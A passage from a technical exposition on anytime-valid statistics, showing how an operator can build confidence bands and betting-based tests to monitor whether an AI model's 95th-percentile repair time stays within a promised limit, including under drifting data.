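For the tails, Howard and Ramdas divide the quantile levels as well as time. In each epoch they place a grid of levels evenly spaced in log odds, log(p/(1−p)), and give each grid point its own line and share of the error level. The grid gets finer with each epoch. At around 1,000 tasks, neighbouring grid points near 0.95 are about 0.2 percentage points apart. A level between two grid points uses its neighbour's bound, with an allowance for the distance.

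The resulting margin for p ≥ 1/2 is

0.5·√(2.1·p(1−p)/t) + 1.5·√(p(1−p)·ℓ/t) + 0.81·ℓ/t,

on the upper side, where ℓ = 1.4·log log(2.1t) + 1.4·log(√t·log(p/(1−p)) + 1) + log(72/α). The first term is the allowance for the distance to the grid, and the new logarithm in ℓ pays for the growing number of grid points. At 1,000 tasks and p = 0.95 the margin is 0.060, so there is still no upper bound. The first one comes at about task 1,390, less than half the wait for the band of constant width. By 10,000 tasks the two margins are 0.017 and 0.028. For comparison, stitching for the 95th percentile alone gives 0.010 at that point.

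#### Bands from coin betting

Clerico, Flynn and Rebeschini (2025), in *Uniform mean estimation for monotonic processes*, obtain a band by a shorter route. They imagine a gambler at every value x, betting on whether the next loss will be at most x. Each gambler uses a strategy named after Krichevsky and Trofimov, which never ends up with less than 1/(2√t) times the wealth of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. For yes-or-no outcomes the logarithm of that best wealth is t·kl(F̂_t(x), F(x)), where

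kl(u, v) = u·log(u/v) + (1−u)·log((1−u)/(1−v))

measures how far a coin of bias v is from an observed share u. Ville's inequality then gives, for a single x, kl(F̂_t(x), F(x)) ≤ log(2√t/α)/t at all times, with probability at least 1 − α. The strategy is itself a beta mixture of bets, with parameters of one half, so for one x the method is close to that of Howard and Ramdas without a tuning number.

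The step to all x at once uses the fact that F never decreases. First map the losses to the interval from 0 to 1 by an increasing function fixed in advance, and let the gamblers be spread evenly over that interval. Their average wealth is again a wealth process, so with probability at least 1 − α it never reaches 1/α. Now take two points x′ < x. If every gambler between them held more than 1/((x−x′)α), the average over everybody would exceed 1/α. At least one gambler in between must therefore hold no more than that, and the usual bound applies at her position with a slightly larger allowance. Because both F and F̂_t increase, her bound also limits F(x) from below in terms of F̂_t(x′): F(x) is at least the smallest v with

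kl(F̂_t(x′), v) ≤ log(2√t / ((x−x′)α)) / t.

The operator may use whichever x′ gives the best result, and Clerico and colleagues show that checking the losses observed so far is enough to find it. A symmetric argument gives the upper limit on F(x).

Suppose the company maps a repair time of L minutes to L/(L + 30), so that 20 minutes becomes 0.4 and 30 minutes becomes 0.5. The distance of 0.1 between them adds log 10 = 2.3 to the logarithm of 2√t/α, which is 7.1 after 1,000 tasks. The company can then conclude from the band that the 95th percentile is at most 30 minutes if at least 977 of those tasks took 20 minutes or less. With the beta-binomial mixture, which covers only the 95th percentile, it needs just 970 tasks, and each can take up to 30 minutes.

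Clerico and colleagues compared their band with those of Howard and Ramdas on data from one artificial distribution, at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 observations. The new band was consistently narrower than the double-stitched band, especially at 100 observations. The band of constant width was much wider than the new band near the ends of the distribution, but slightly narrower in the middle at larger sample sizes. This fits the theory, because the new band uses the Krichevsky–Trofimov strategy and so narrows only at a rate of √(log t / t). Another betting strategy could reach the iterated-logarithm rate, but with a more complicated formula.

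One artificial example is weak evidence for a general ranking. The result also depends on how the losses are mapped to the unit interval, whereas the bands of Howard and Ramdas depend only on the order of the losses. A map that squeezes all ordinary repair times into a tiny part of the interval makes the distances x − x′ small and the band wider. This widening is limited because the band depends on the distance only through its logarithm. A company that knows roughly where its limits will be can choose the map accordingly, provided it does so before the data arrive.

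### A few levels or all of them

If the company knows in advance which quantiles it cares about, it can run a separate confidence sequence for each and divide α among them. Suppose it monitors the median, the 95th percentile and the 99th percentile, each at an error level of 0.05/3. At 1,000 tasks, the mixture's interval for the 95th percentile would run from the 925th to the 972nd loss, instead of from the 928th to the 970th. With ten quantiles it would run from the 922nd to the 974th loss, and with a hundred from the 917th to the 978th.

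Dividing the error level α among several quantiles widens each interval only slightly, because the boundary depends on α only through a logarithm. Even with a hundred levels, the interval at this sample size is much narrower than either band of Howard and Ramdas, neither of which has an upper bound yet. The intervals for a hundred levels spaced one percentage point apart also form a coarse band, since the interval for the 94.5th percentile can take its lower end from the 94th and its upper end from the 95th. The shares of α can be unequal, so a company whose contracts all refer to the 95th percentile can give that level most of α and divide the rest among the others.

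A confidence sequence for one quantile or one probability is enough for some questions that seem to need a band. A sequence for the 95th percentile can be checked against any limit on that percentile, so it still works without adjustment if a new customer demands 25 minutes instead of 30. An operator who wants to know how often the 30-minute limit is exceeded can use a confidence sequence for that single probability.

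Whether α must be divided among several limits depends on the claim being made. Suppose the company promises that the 95th percentile is at most 30 minutes and the 99th is at most two hours, and it gives a single assurance that both limits are met once both upper bounds are within them. If this assurance is false, at least one limit is broken, and the upper bound for that percentile must have failed. Each one-sided sequence can therefore use the full error level of 5%, provided the true percentiles stay constant. But if an alarm goes off when either limit appears to be broken, both sequences can cause a false alarm, so they have to share the 5%. They also have to share it if the company wants to announce each assurance separately and be 95% certain that none of its announcements is wrong.

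A band is worth its extra width when somebody will choose the level or the limit after looking at the data and a list of levels fixed beforehand would be too coarse. This happens, for example, when engineers search the whole distribution for the point where a new version of the assistant has become worse. With a few hundred or a few thousand tasks and a focus on the upper tail, the coin-betting band is the natural first choice. The double-stitched band is an alternative that does not require mapping the losses to the unit interval. All these bands assume that the distribution stays the same. *Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) drops that assumption and gives bands for the average of the distributions so far, but these bands narrow more slowly than the iterated-logarithm rate that is possible when the losses are independent and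 identically distributed.

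## Betting against a limit on the quantile

The operator can test whether the assistant has broken the 30-minute promise by letting a gambler bet that tasks will exceed the limit. The gambler's wealth measures the evidence against the promise, so the operator doesn't need an interval for the 95th percentile.

### The wealth process

Write 1{L_t > q0} for the number that is 1 if task t is an exceedance and 0 otherwise. The hypothesis is that the p-quantile is at most q0, so each task has a probability of at most 1 − p of being an exceedance, whatever happened before it. The gambler starts with K_0 = 1, and after t tasks her wealth is

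K_t = ∏ (1 + λ_i·(1{L_i > q0} − (1 − p))),

where the product runs over the first t tasks and λ_i is her bet on task i. (The λ of the straight-line boundaries was part of an exponent, so its values are on a different scale.)

An exceedance multiplies her wealth by 1 + λp, and any other task multiplies it by 1 − λ(1 − p). For the 95th percentile, she stakes a share 0.05λ of her wealth on the next task being an exceedance. If it is, she gets back 20 times her stake, and otherwise she loses the stake. These odds are fair if the exceedance rate is exactly 5% and unfavourable to her if it is lower.

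The largest permitted bet is λ = 1/(1 − p), or 20 in the example, which stakes all her wealth. With a larger bet, an ordinary task would make her wealth negative, and Ville's inequality would no longer apply. The smallest permitted bet is zero. A negative λ would be a bet that exceedances are rarer than 5%, which may well be true when the company keeps its promise. In that case, her wealth would tend to grow even though the hypothesis is true.

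*Bet on Features* (Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues, 2026) audits quantile forecasts, mostly by testing whether the share of outcomes at or below the forecast is exactly right, so it allows bets in both directions. This exact test is unreliable when outcomes have ties. In a simulation with perfect forecasts of small counts, it gave too many false alarms, while an average of two accounts, each betting in one direction only, remained valid. The company's hypothesis is an inequality and its gambler bets in one direction, so ties at 30 minutes don't cause this problem.

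#### Why she must bet first

Given the past, the gambler's expected wealth after task t is

K_(t−1)·(1 + λ_t·(P(L_t > q0 | past) − (1 − p))),

which is at most K_(t−1) if the hypothesis is true. This calculation treats λ_t as a known number, so she has to choose it before she sees the loss. A gambler who could choose afterwards would bet 20 on every exceedance and nothing on the other tasks. She would never lose, and the first exceedance would take her wealth to exactly 20. An operator makes a milder version of the same mistake by fitting λ to the whole log, including the tasks on which the gambler then bets. She is free to use anything known beforehand, such as earlier losses or the day of the week.

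The operator raises an alarm when K_t reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. Antonov and colleagues checked this rule on 1,000 simulated sales series of 1,460 days each, with perfect forecasts at 99 quantile levels and bets that an algorithm learned as each series progressed. The share of series with a false alarm stayed close to 5%.

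The false-alarm probability is at most 5% even when the gambler bets badly. A gambler who stakes everything on the first task raises an alarm immediately if that task's loss exceeds the limit, and otherwise goes bankrupt and can never raise one. She will usually miss the problem even when losses exceed the limit far more often than promised.

### The best bet against a known rate

Suppose the true exceedance rate is r, above the permitted 1 − p. Wealth multiplies from task to task, so its logarithm adds up, and with a constant bet the logarithm grows by an average of

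g(λ) = r·log(1 + λp) + (1 − r)·log(1 − λ(1 − p))

per task. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best constant bet,

λ* = (r − (1 − p)) / (p(1 − p)).

This bet multiplies wealth by r/(1 − p) after an exceedance and by (1 − r)/p after any other task. Each factor is the probability of the outcome under the rate r divided by its probability under the limit rate 1 − p, so the product K_t is a likelihood ratio. The growth rate g(λ*) equals kl(r, 1 − p), the same distance between two coins as in the coin-betting band. Antonov and colleagues derive this bet and call it Kelly betting, after a 1956 paper on gambling and information. Ramdas and colleagues give the general rule that the likelihood ratio is the growth-optimal bet whenever the hypothesis and the alternative are both single distributions.

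The formula can also be inverted to give the exceedance rate for which each permitted λ is the best bet, r = (1 − p) + λp(1 − p). Choosing a bet is therefore the same as guessing the exceedance rate. A bet of 0 corresponds to a rate of 5% and a bet of 20 to a rate of 100%.

Suppose the assistant has got worse and 10% of tasks are now exceedances. The best bet is 0.05/0.0475, or about 1.05, so the gambler stakes 5.3% of her money each time. An exceedance doubles her wealth, and any other task multiplies it by 0.947. Her log wealth grows by an average of

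0.1·log 2 + 0.9·log(0.947) = 0.0207

per task. An alarm requires log 20 = 3.0, which takes roughly 145 tasks.

The average wait is somewhat longer than that because wealth usually jumps past 20. By Wald's identity, the average log wealth at the alarm equals the growth rate times the average wait. The alarm always comes on a task that doubles the wealth, so wealth at that moment is between 20 and 40, and the average wait is between 145 and 179 tasks. The standard deviation of the wait is around 130 tasks. The fastest possible alarm takes five tasks, all of them exceedances.

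The exponential process with Hoeffding's term λ²/8 would grow by at most 0.005 per task here and need about 600 tasks. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020), by Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas, gives one reason for this slower growth. Hoeffding's factor has an expected value below 1 even at the hypothesized value, whereas the betting factor has an expected value of exactly 1.

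The table gives log 20 divided by the growth rate, with the best bet in each case.

| True exceedance rate, relative to the permitted one | p = 0.95 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 3,020 | 15,800 | 159,000 |
| 1.5 times | 522 | 2,740 | 27,700 |
| 2 times | 145 | 765 | 7,700 |
| 3 times | 43 | 228 | 2,310 |

The number of exceedances needed hardly depends on the quantile level. If the rate has doubled, the gambler needs about 15 in each of the table's three columns, but she waits longer for each one at higher levels. At 50 tasks a day, she would detect a doubling in three days at the 95th percentile and in five months at the 99.9th. Small violations also take longer to detect. When the allowed rate is 5%, detecting a rate of 6% takes about 20 times as long as detecting 10%.

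All these numbers assume that she knows the true rate. If she bets 1.05 and the rate is 7%, her log wealth falls on average, because this bet makes money only at rates above about 7.2%. With the best bet for that rate, 0.42, she would have needed about 800 tasks. At a rate of 10%, any constant bet above 2.56 loses money in the long run, even though the promise is clearly broken.

### When the rate is unknown

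The simplest remedy is to estimate the rate from earlier tasks and use the estimate in the formula for λ*. In one simulation, Antonov and colleagues add two imaginary observations at the permitted rate to the record and cap the bet at 0.5. The imaginary observations keep one early exceedance from triggering a huge bet. Their baseline comes from e-backtesting, a betting method for checking banks' risk forecasts. It divides its starting capital between two accounts, with bets based on the rate over the entire history in one and over the last 90 rounds in the other. It places no bets for 20 rounds and never stakes more than half of an account. Using only recent rounds lets the gambler react faster to a change but makes her estimates noisier. With a permitted rate of 5%, 90 tasks contain only 4.5 exceedances on average.

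She can avoid estimating the rate by dividing her first dollar among several constant bets. Suppose she splits it equally among four accounts, whose bets are the best ones for true rates of 6%, 7.5%, 10% and 20%. If the true rate is 10%, it is enough for the third account to grow from 0.25 to 20, which requires log growth of log 80 instead of log 20. This raises the rough wait from 145 tasks to at most 212. If the true rate is 6%, the wait rises from 3,020 to about 4,400. In both cases she waits at most 46% longer than a gambler who knew the rate. If the true rate lies between two of her guesses, the nearest accounts still make money, but more slowly than an account with the best bet for that rate.

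For coin flips, estimating and mixing can be equivalent. If the gambler estimates the exceedance rate as (S + a)/(n + a + b), where S is the number of exceedances among the n earlier tasks, and always makes the corresponding bet, her wealth equals that of a beta mixture with parameters a and b. The Krichevsky–Trofimov strategy is the case a = b = 1/2. In the worst case, it would lengthen the wait from 145 tasks to about 320 when the exceedance rate is 10%. However, the equality holds only if she also makes the negative bets that follow from estimates below 5%, which the test of the company's promise does not allow. If she sets those bets to zero, her wealth remains valid but no longer equals that of a mixture. To get a true mixture, she must spread her capital only over rates above 5%.

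#### Bets from online learning

Online learning algorithms adjust the bet after every task. Online gradient descent, for example, moves λ a small step in the direction that would have made more money on the last task. Regret is the log wealth of the best constant bet in hindsight minus the log wealth of the learner. According to the standard bounds that Antonov and colleagues collect, regret grows at most like √T over T tasks for gradient descent and for follow-the-regularized-leader, which picks the bet that would have done best so far, with a penalty on large bets. Regret grows at most like log T for the online Newton step, which also uses the curvature of the logarithm. If the limit stays broken, regret eventually becomes negligible for all three methods, because the gain in log wealth grows in proportion to T. But an alarm requires only 3.0 units of log wealth, so a regret of the same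 size doubles the wait.

Antonov and colleagues turn regret bounds into a bound on the expected time to an alarm, without assuming independent observations. The theorem keeps λ between −0.5 and 0.5, which adds only a modest delay in the running example. A constant bet of 0.5 needs about 186 tasks at a rate of 10%, compared with 145 for the best bet. But the bound is very loose. It includes a term 1/(2κ²), where κ measures the gambler's guaranteed edge. Here κ is at most 0.05²/4, so this term alone is at least 1.28 million tasks. The theorem is useful as a proof that a learner will eventually detect a persistent violation, but simulation gives an operator a better estimate of how long detection will take.

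#### A mixture over many scales

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Online Inference for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, construct a mixture for all sample sizes. They estimate quantiles of the total reward that a decision-making policy collects. In the simplest case, they bet on the quantile residual, which is 1 if an outcome falls below the candidate quantile and 0 otherwise, minus the quantile level. They number their accounts k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. For a single quantile, account k receives a share

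w_k = 6/(π²(k + 1)²)

of the capital, half of it for each direction, and uses the constant bet

λ_k = min(1/2, √(2^(−k)·log(4/(α·w_k)))).

Account k suits sample sizes around 2^k, so the right account for t tasks is roughly number log₂ t, and its share shrinks only like 1/(log t)². This lowers log wealth by about 2·log log t, so the confidence intervals narrow at the iterated-logarithm rate, which Cheng and Zhang prove is also the fastest possible in their setting. The method resembles stitching, with accounts in place of lines.

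At α = 0.05, the first six accounts all use the maximum bet of 1/2 and together hold 91% of the capital, while the account for about 1,000 tasks holds 0.5%. With the company's exceedances at a rate of 10%, the mixture would need about 280 tasks to reject. Part of this wait is unnecessary, because Cheng and Zhang reject only when wealth reaches 2/α, although 1/α would be enough for coverage. For an operator with a few plausible rates in mind, a few accounts tuned to those rates are simpler and faster.

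### Betting with a deadline

Growth-optimal bets suit a gambler who can play for as long as she likes. Suppose a customer's trial ends after 100 tasks, and the company wants the best chance of an alarm before then. With one task left and a wealth of 5, the gambler needs a fourfold gain to raise the alarm. The growth-optimal bet of 1.05 can at most double her wealth, so it cannot raise an alarm. A bet of 3.16 quadruples her wealth if there is an exceedance, so at a true rate of 10% it gives her a 10% chance of an alarm.

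Voráček and Orabona (2025), in *STaR-Bets*, build a betting method on this idea. At each step, only the number of rounds left and the factor by which wealth still has to grow should matter. The gambler should stop once she reaches the target, and she should never finish with money that is too little to reject the hypothesis but could have gone into a bolder bet. If she always ends with either nothing or exactly 1/α, and the game is fair under the hypothesis, her false-rejection probability is exactly α. (The proposition in the paper prints 1 − α, but its proof gives α.)

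Applied to Hoeffding's process, this means recomputing the tuned bet before every observation:

λ_t = √(8·log(1/(α·K_(t−1))) / (n − t + 1)),

where n is the deadline. Voráček and Orabona prove that the recalculated version rejects whenever the ordinary fixed-sample Hoeffding test does, and sometimes when it doesn't. In one of their simulated runs, a test based on Bernstein's inequality reached the required wealth but later lost it, while the recalculating version stopped in time. An operator who monitors continuously would have stopped both at the target, so part of the improvement matters only to someone who waits until the end.

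*Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (Taga, Oymak and Shekhar, 2026) treats betting with a deadline as a control problem whose state is the time and the gambler's log wealth. If she is on schedule, with enough rounds left for Kelly betting to reach the target reliably, strategies that often bet very differently from Kelly do worse. If she is far behind, a bolder constant bet can have a better chance than Kelly's of reaching the target, and if she is ahead, a more cautious one can. The theorems support these claims only under restrictive conditions, and the example for the main theorem has 50,000 observations left.

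Taga and colleagues therefore also train a neural network on synthetic data to choose the bets. They report state-of-the-art results for limited horizons, including simulations with 100 observations in which the hypothesized mean was 0.45 and the true mean was 0.40. Those means are far from a 5% exceedance rate, so the network's advantage may not carry over to monitoring a tail. The false-alarm guarantee still holds however badly the network bets, provided that each bet is permitted and depends only on the past.

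The company can also use a much simpler rule with a deadline to monitor exceedances of a fixed limit. Taga and colleagues cite a result by Koning and Van Meer (2026) that a test planned for a fixed sample size can become valid under continuous monitoring without losing power. If the exceedance rate is at most 5%, the probability of ten or more exceedances in 100 tasks is at most 2.8%. The number of exceedances never falls, so the company can raise an alarm at the tenth one, provided it comes within the first 100 tasks, without increasing this probability. At a true rate of 10%, this rule has a 55% chance of raising an alarm by the deadline, compared with 42% for the constant bet of 1.05.

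The extra power lasts only until the deadline. If the alarm hasn't gone off by task 100, the company is left with no evidence and can't continue the count without a new error budget. It can hedge by giving half of the starting capital to a deadline strategy and half to an open-ended one. Halving the capital lowers each strategy's log capital by log 2, which takes about 34 tasks to make up at a growth rate of 0.0207.

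### Reversing the bet

For an assurance, the operator tests the opposite hypothesis, that the exceedance rate is above 1 − p. The gambler now bets on tasks that stay within the limit:

K_t = ∏ (1 + λ_i·((1 − p) − 1{L_i > q0})), with λ_i between 0 and 1/p.

A task without an exceedance (a clean task) multiplies her wealth by 1 + λ(1 − p), and an exceedance multiplies it by 1 − λp. A clean task can raise her wealth by at most 5.3% in this bet, so the assurance always takes time. When she bets against the promise, a single exceedance can multiply her wealth by up to 20.

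If she stakes everything, with λ = 1/p, each clean task multiplies her wealth by 1/p and any exceedance bankrupts her. After n clean tasks her wealth is p^(−n), which for p = 0.95 first passes 20 at n = 59. A single planned check also requires 59 clean tasks. Continuous monitoring requires no more than that because the strategy can succeed only if the first 59 tasks are all clean. For the 99th percentile the number is 299, and for the 99.9th it is 2,995.

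A single exceedance permanently reduces this strategy's wealth to zero. The assistant with exponential repair times, whose exceedance rate is 3.57%, has a 12% chance of completing 59 tasks in a row without one. Even an assistant with a rate of 1% would have a 45% chance of at least one exceedance in 59 tasks.

A gambler who stakes at most half of her money survives. Each clean task then multiplies her wealth by 1.026, so she needs 116 of them if there are no exceedances. An exceedance halves her wealth, and she needs about 27 more clean tasks to make up for it. This is the best constant bet for an assistant with an exceedance rate of 2.5%. In general, the best reversed bet is

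λ* = ((1 − p) − r) / (p(1 − p)),

and wealth again becomes a likelihood ratio. With the best bet, the assurance takes roughly 120 tasks at a true rate of 1%, 250 at 2%, 610 at 3% and 2,660 at 4%. A company that wants to give quick assurances therefore needs an assistant that is much better than its promise. The exponential example takes about 1,250 tasks, and longer if the gambler has to learn the rate.

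### From one limit to every limit

A test of the 30-minute limit becomes a confidence sequence if the operator runs it for every possible limit at once. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* describes the procedure for means in four steps, and it works the same way for quantiles:

1. For each candidate value x, take the hypothesis that the p-quantile is x.
2. Let a separate gambler bet against each candidate, using exceedances of x.
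3. Reject x once its gambler's wealth reaches 1/α.
4. Report all candidates that remain.

The operator doesn't have to divide α among the infinitely many candidates, because the confidence sequence fails only if it rejects the true quantile, and Ville's inequality limits the probability of that to α. If the gamblers bet on exceedances, a large number of exceedances leads to the rejection of candidates that are too low, which gives a lower bound on the quantile. Betting on clean tasks gives an upper bound. For a two-sided interval, each candidate's gambler splits her first dollar between the two directions.

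Betting on a mean requires a numerical search over a continuum or grid of candidates, as Voráček and Orabona explain. For a quantile, a finite list is enough, because the wealth for a candidate x depends only on which losses are above x, at least if the gamblers for different candidates all follow the same rule. If no task took between 31 and 32 minutes, moving x from 31 to 32 doesn't change the wealth. After t tasks there are therefore at most t + 1 different levels of wealth, and as x varies, the wealth changes only at observed losses. When a new loss falls between two old ones, it splits that gap in two, and the gamblers on both sides have the same history up to that point.

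Storing every loss can become a burden over a long deployment. Cheng and Zhang instead group observations into bins that get finer with each epoch, and they credit each gambler with the least she could have earned given the bin. The intervals become slightly wider but keep their coverage. With the coarsest setting they allow, the number of bins grows only like √t.

#### When the result is an interval

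With a mixture of constant bets, a gambler's wealth depends only on t and the number S of losses above x, and the order of the losses doesn't matter. Each account is worth

(1 + λp)^S·(1 − λ(1 − p))^(t−S),

which is an exponential function of S. A sum of such functions is convex, so the values of S at which total wealth stays below 1/α have no gaps between them. Because S can only fall as x rises, the surviving candidates have no gaps either. They form an interval, and its ends are order statistics, as with the beta-binomial mixture.

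Adaptive bets may break this pattern, because wealth then depends on the order of the losses. Suppose each gambler sets her bet on exceedances based on the last 50 tasks. Early in the deployment, several tasks take 35 minutes. The gambler against 30 minutes raises her bet, then loses half of her starting money over a long run without exceedances. The gambler against 40 minutes has seen no exceedances, so she hasn't bet and still has all her money. After 50 tasks without an exceedance of either limit, both make the same bets. If repair times then jump to an hour, both gain at the same rate, and the gambler against 40 reaches 20 first. For a while, the procedure rejects 40 minutes as the 95th percentile but not 30, although a percentile above 40 is also above 30.

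The operator cannot generally fill the gap by rejecting everything below 40 as well. Ville's inequality limits the chance that the gambler betting against the true quantile will reject it. But if the true quantile is 30, one of the many gamblers betting against larger values may get lucky, and filling the gap would then reject 30 too. The operator must instead keep every value between the smallest and largest that were not rejected, which makes the interval wider. A company that had set a 40-minute limit before monitoring began may still raise the alarm, since it was running only that one test.

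The problem disappears if all gamblers make the same bet on each task, even if that bet changes over time. Raising x can only turn exceedances into clean tasks, which lowers the wealth of any gambler betting on exceedances. The rejected values therefore lie below the values that remain. The common bet can follow a fixed schedule or adapt to one chosen series, such as exceedances of 30 minutes.

For a schedule, *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* gives a useful guide. With Hoeffding's process, the half-width of the interval is

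(log(2/α) + Σλ_i²/8) / Σλ_i.

A constant bet makes both sums grow in proportion to t, which is why the straight-line interval stops narrowing. Bets that shrink like 1/t keep the numerator bounded, but the denominator then grows only like log t, so the interval narrows extremely slowly. The recommended bets shrink at order 1/√(t·log t), which gives a width of about √(log t / t), as a mixture does. This schedule is meant for estimating a quantile, where the errors still to be ruled out keep getting smaller. To detect a doubling of the exceedance rate, the bet should stay near 1.05 regardless of t.

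## What the guarantee means when the losses drift

The quantile intervals built so far assume that every loss comes from the same distribution. If the 95th percentile of repair times differs between May and October, there is no single 95th percentile for a confidence sequence to cover.

Let F_t(x) be the probability, given the log before task t, that task t needs at most x minutes of repair. The task's exceedance rate, r_t = 1 − F_t(30), is then the probability that it needs more than 30 minutes. The log holds only one loss from each F_t, which Hultberg and colleagues note is generally too little to estimate any single F_t. The operator can still test claims about all of these distributions together.

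### Three possible promises

The strictest promise is that no task has an exceedance rate above the permitted one, whatever came before it:

r_t ≤ 1 − p for every t.

The betting test's null hypothesis is that the rate is at most 5% on every task. A rejection is evidence that the rate was above 5% on at least one task, but it doesn't identify the task or show that the rate is still above 5%.

A more lenient promise concerns the running average of the rates:

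(r_1 + … + r_t)/t ≤ 1 − p for every t.

When the limit applies only to the average, good months can offset later bad ones. This guarantee is weaker than one that holds for every task, but if the average exceeds the limit, at least one task must have exceeded it too.

The operator can also average the whole distributions,

F̄_t(x) = (F_1(x) + … + F_t(x))/t,

and report the p-quantile of F̄_t. This quantile is at most q0 exactly when F̄_t(q0) ≥ p, which means that the running average of the exceedance rates for q0 is at most 1 − p. With a limit fixed at 30 minutes, the promise about this quantile is therefore the same as the promise about the running average. The averaged distribution needs methods of its own only if the operator wants to know the percentile in minutes, or wants to check limits that nobody chose beforehand.

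The quantile of the averaged distribution can differ from the average of the quantiles. Suppose every task needs either 10 or 45 minutes of repair, and two months have equally many tasks. If 4% of tasks need 45 minutes in the first month and 10% do in the second, the monthly 95th percentiles are 10 and 45 minutes. Their average, 27.5, is under a limit of 30. But over both months 7% of tasks need 45 minutes, so the 95th percentile of the averaged distribution is 45. If the shares are 1% and 8% instead, the monthly percentiles are the same, but the overall share is 4.5% and the 95th percentile of the averaged distribution is 10 minutes.

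### Why adaptive bets cannot test an average

In the betting test, task t multiplies the gambler's expected wealth by 1 + λ_t(r_t − 0.05), which is at most 1 under the every-task promise. The false-alarm guarantee therefore holds even if the exceedance rate changes every day, as long as it stays at or below 5%, and the losses may depend on one another in any way. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses such a product of bets to monitor machine-learning systems without assuming anything about how the data change.

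The same test can raise an alarm that is correct about the every-task promise but false about the running average. Suppose 8% of tasks are exceedances on Fridays and 4% on the other four working days. If monitoring starts on a Monday and each day brings the same number of tasks, the running average never rises above 4.8%. A gambler who bets only on Fridays can still make money. With the best bet for a rate of 8%, her log wealth grows by an average of 0.0081 per Friday task, so her wealth reaches 20 and raises the alarm after roughly 370 Friday tasks. At 50 tasks a day, that takes seven or eight weeks.

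For small bets, her expected gain in log wealth depends mainly on the sum of λ_i(r_i − 0.05). By choosing when to bet, she gives some tasks more weight than others, while the running average weights them all equally. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore use betting-based bounds only where all losses have the same mean.

A gambler who never changes her bet escapes the problem. With a constant λ, the product of her expected factors over t tasks is at most

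(1 + λ(r̄_t − 0.05))^t,

where r̄_t is the running average, because a geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean. This is at most 1 whenever the running average is within the limit. If we divide her wealth by the product of the expected factors, the result is the wealth from a fair game. While the average is within the limit, her own wealth is no larger than that, so Ville's inequality still applies. The argument also covers a gambler who splits her first dollar among several constant bets.

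#### What remains of the assurance

When the bet is reversed, a constant λ gives an assurance about the running average. If the wealth of the gambler who bets on clean tasks reaches 1/α, the company may claim that the average exceedance rate so far is at most 5%. Timans and colleagues point out that an assurance stays true indefinitely when the distribution is fixed. But the claim covers only past tasks, so under drift the next task may already be worse.

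An operator cannot get comparable assurance that the exceedance rate was low enough on every task, though the log can provide evidence that some rate was too high. For example, if the assistant had a 50% exceedance rate on one task last week, the log would contain only one loss from that task, and that loss would have had an even chance of being within the limit.

### Empirical-Bernstein bounds

For a running average, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a conjugate-mixture empirical-Bernstein bound, which they take from Howard and colleagues. Write X_i for the outcome of task i, here 1 for an exceedance and 0 otherwise, and f_i for a forecast of X_i from the earlier outcomes, such as their average. For a constant λ between 0 and 1, the process

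exp(λ·Σ(X_i − r_i) − ψ(λ)·Σ(X_i − f_i)²), with ψ(λ) = −log(1 − λ) − λ,

has an expected next value no larger than its current one, for any sequence of rates. By Ville's inequality and a rearrangement, with probability at least 1 − α the running average r̄_t is at all times greater than

(number of exceedances)/t − (log(1/α) + ψ(λ)·Σ(X_i − f_i)²)/(λt).

The unknown rates enter the process only through their sum, so the bound applies to their plain average, however the rates change over time. If λ changed from task to task, the sum would be weighted, and the bound would again apply to the wrong average. The process uses squared forecast errors in place of a known variance. The conjugate mixture averages this process over many values of λ, with weights that make the integral tractable, but the operator still has to compute the resulting bound numerically.

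This generality makes alarms slower for plain exceedances. With a limit of 5% and a steady exceedance rate of 10%, the empirical-Bernstein process with the best λ grows by about 0.010 per task, so an alarm takes roughly 290 tasks, compared with 145 for the best constant bet. A constant bet is therefore the better test of a single permitted rate, while the empirical-Bernstein bound is more useful for estimating the running average.

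Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the bound on a drifting stream of cases from two overlapping classes. Their classifier was optimal when class 1 made up 25% of the cases. They raised that share by ten percentage points after every 200 cases, up to 85%, which steadily raised the classifier's error rate. Among the bounds they compared, only this one was valid for the running error rate, and the resulting test consistently detected the harmful increase. On data that did not drift, the betting bound was generally tighter than this one only at small sample sizes, so allowing for drift loosened the bound only a little.

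### Testing the every-task promise

Timans and colleagues monitor losses between 0 and 1 and test whether the expected loss, given the past, is within a permitted level at every step. Exceedances are the special case in which each loss is 0 or 1. They use an approximation to the growth-optimal bet,

λ_t = (m − ε)/(v + (m − ε)²),

where ε is the permitted level and m and v are the mean and variance of the earlier losses. They set negative values to zero and cap the bet at half the largest permitted one. For the company, with ε = 5% and an estimated exceedance rate of 10%, the formula gives a bet of 0.54, about half the best one. Such a bet would lengthen the rough wait for an alarm from 145 to 180 tasks.

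Their experiments use models with an adjustable decision threshold, such as the score above which a model flags an image as an outlier. Each candidate threshold gets its own gambler, and the procedure discards a threshold when its gambler's wealth reaches 1/α. The false-alarm guarantee applies to each threshold separately, so it doesn't cover an operator who keeps switching to whichever surviving threshold looks best.

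They used three data streams:

- The outlier stream mixed everyday photographs with pictures of house numbers, and the share of house numbers rose by five percentage points every 200 steps. An error was a flagged photograph or a missed house number.
- The satellite stream consisted of images from 2013 to 2017. The classifier, trained on images from 2002 to 2012, predicted a set of possible land uses, and an error was a set without the correct one.
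- The turbine stream contained about 12,000 recordings from a naval gas turbine whose compressor slowly wore out. A model trained on its healthy state predicted an interval for the compressor's condition, and an error was an interval that missed it.

The permitted error rate and false-alarm probability were both 10%, and each setting had 50 runs. The table gives the mean number of steps from when the true error rate passed 10% to the alarm, with one observation per step. The plain average rule raises the alarm as soon as the observed average loss passes 10%. The last column gives the share of thresholds at which this rule raised false alarms in more than 10% of runs.

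| Stream | Window | Product of bets | Empirical-Bernstein test | Plain average | Plain average, thresholds with too many false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers | none | 563 | 807 | 408 | 4% |
| Outliers | 50 | 349 | 833 | 77 | 71% |
| Satellite | none | 262 | 324 | 166 | 2% |
| Satellite | 50 | 239 | 334 | 101 | 6% |
| Turbine | none | 1,416 | 3,527 | 1,373 | 0% |
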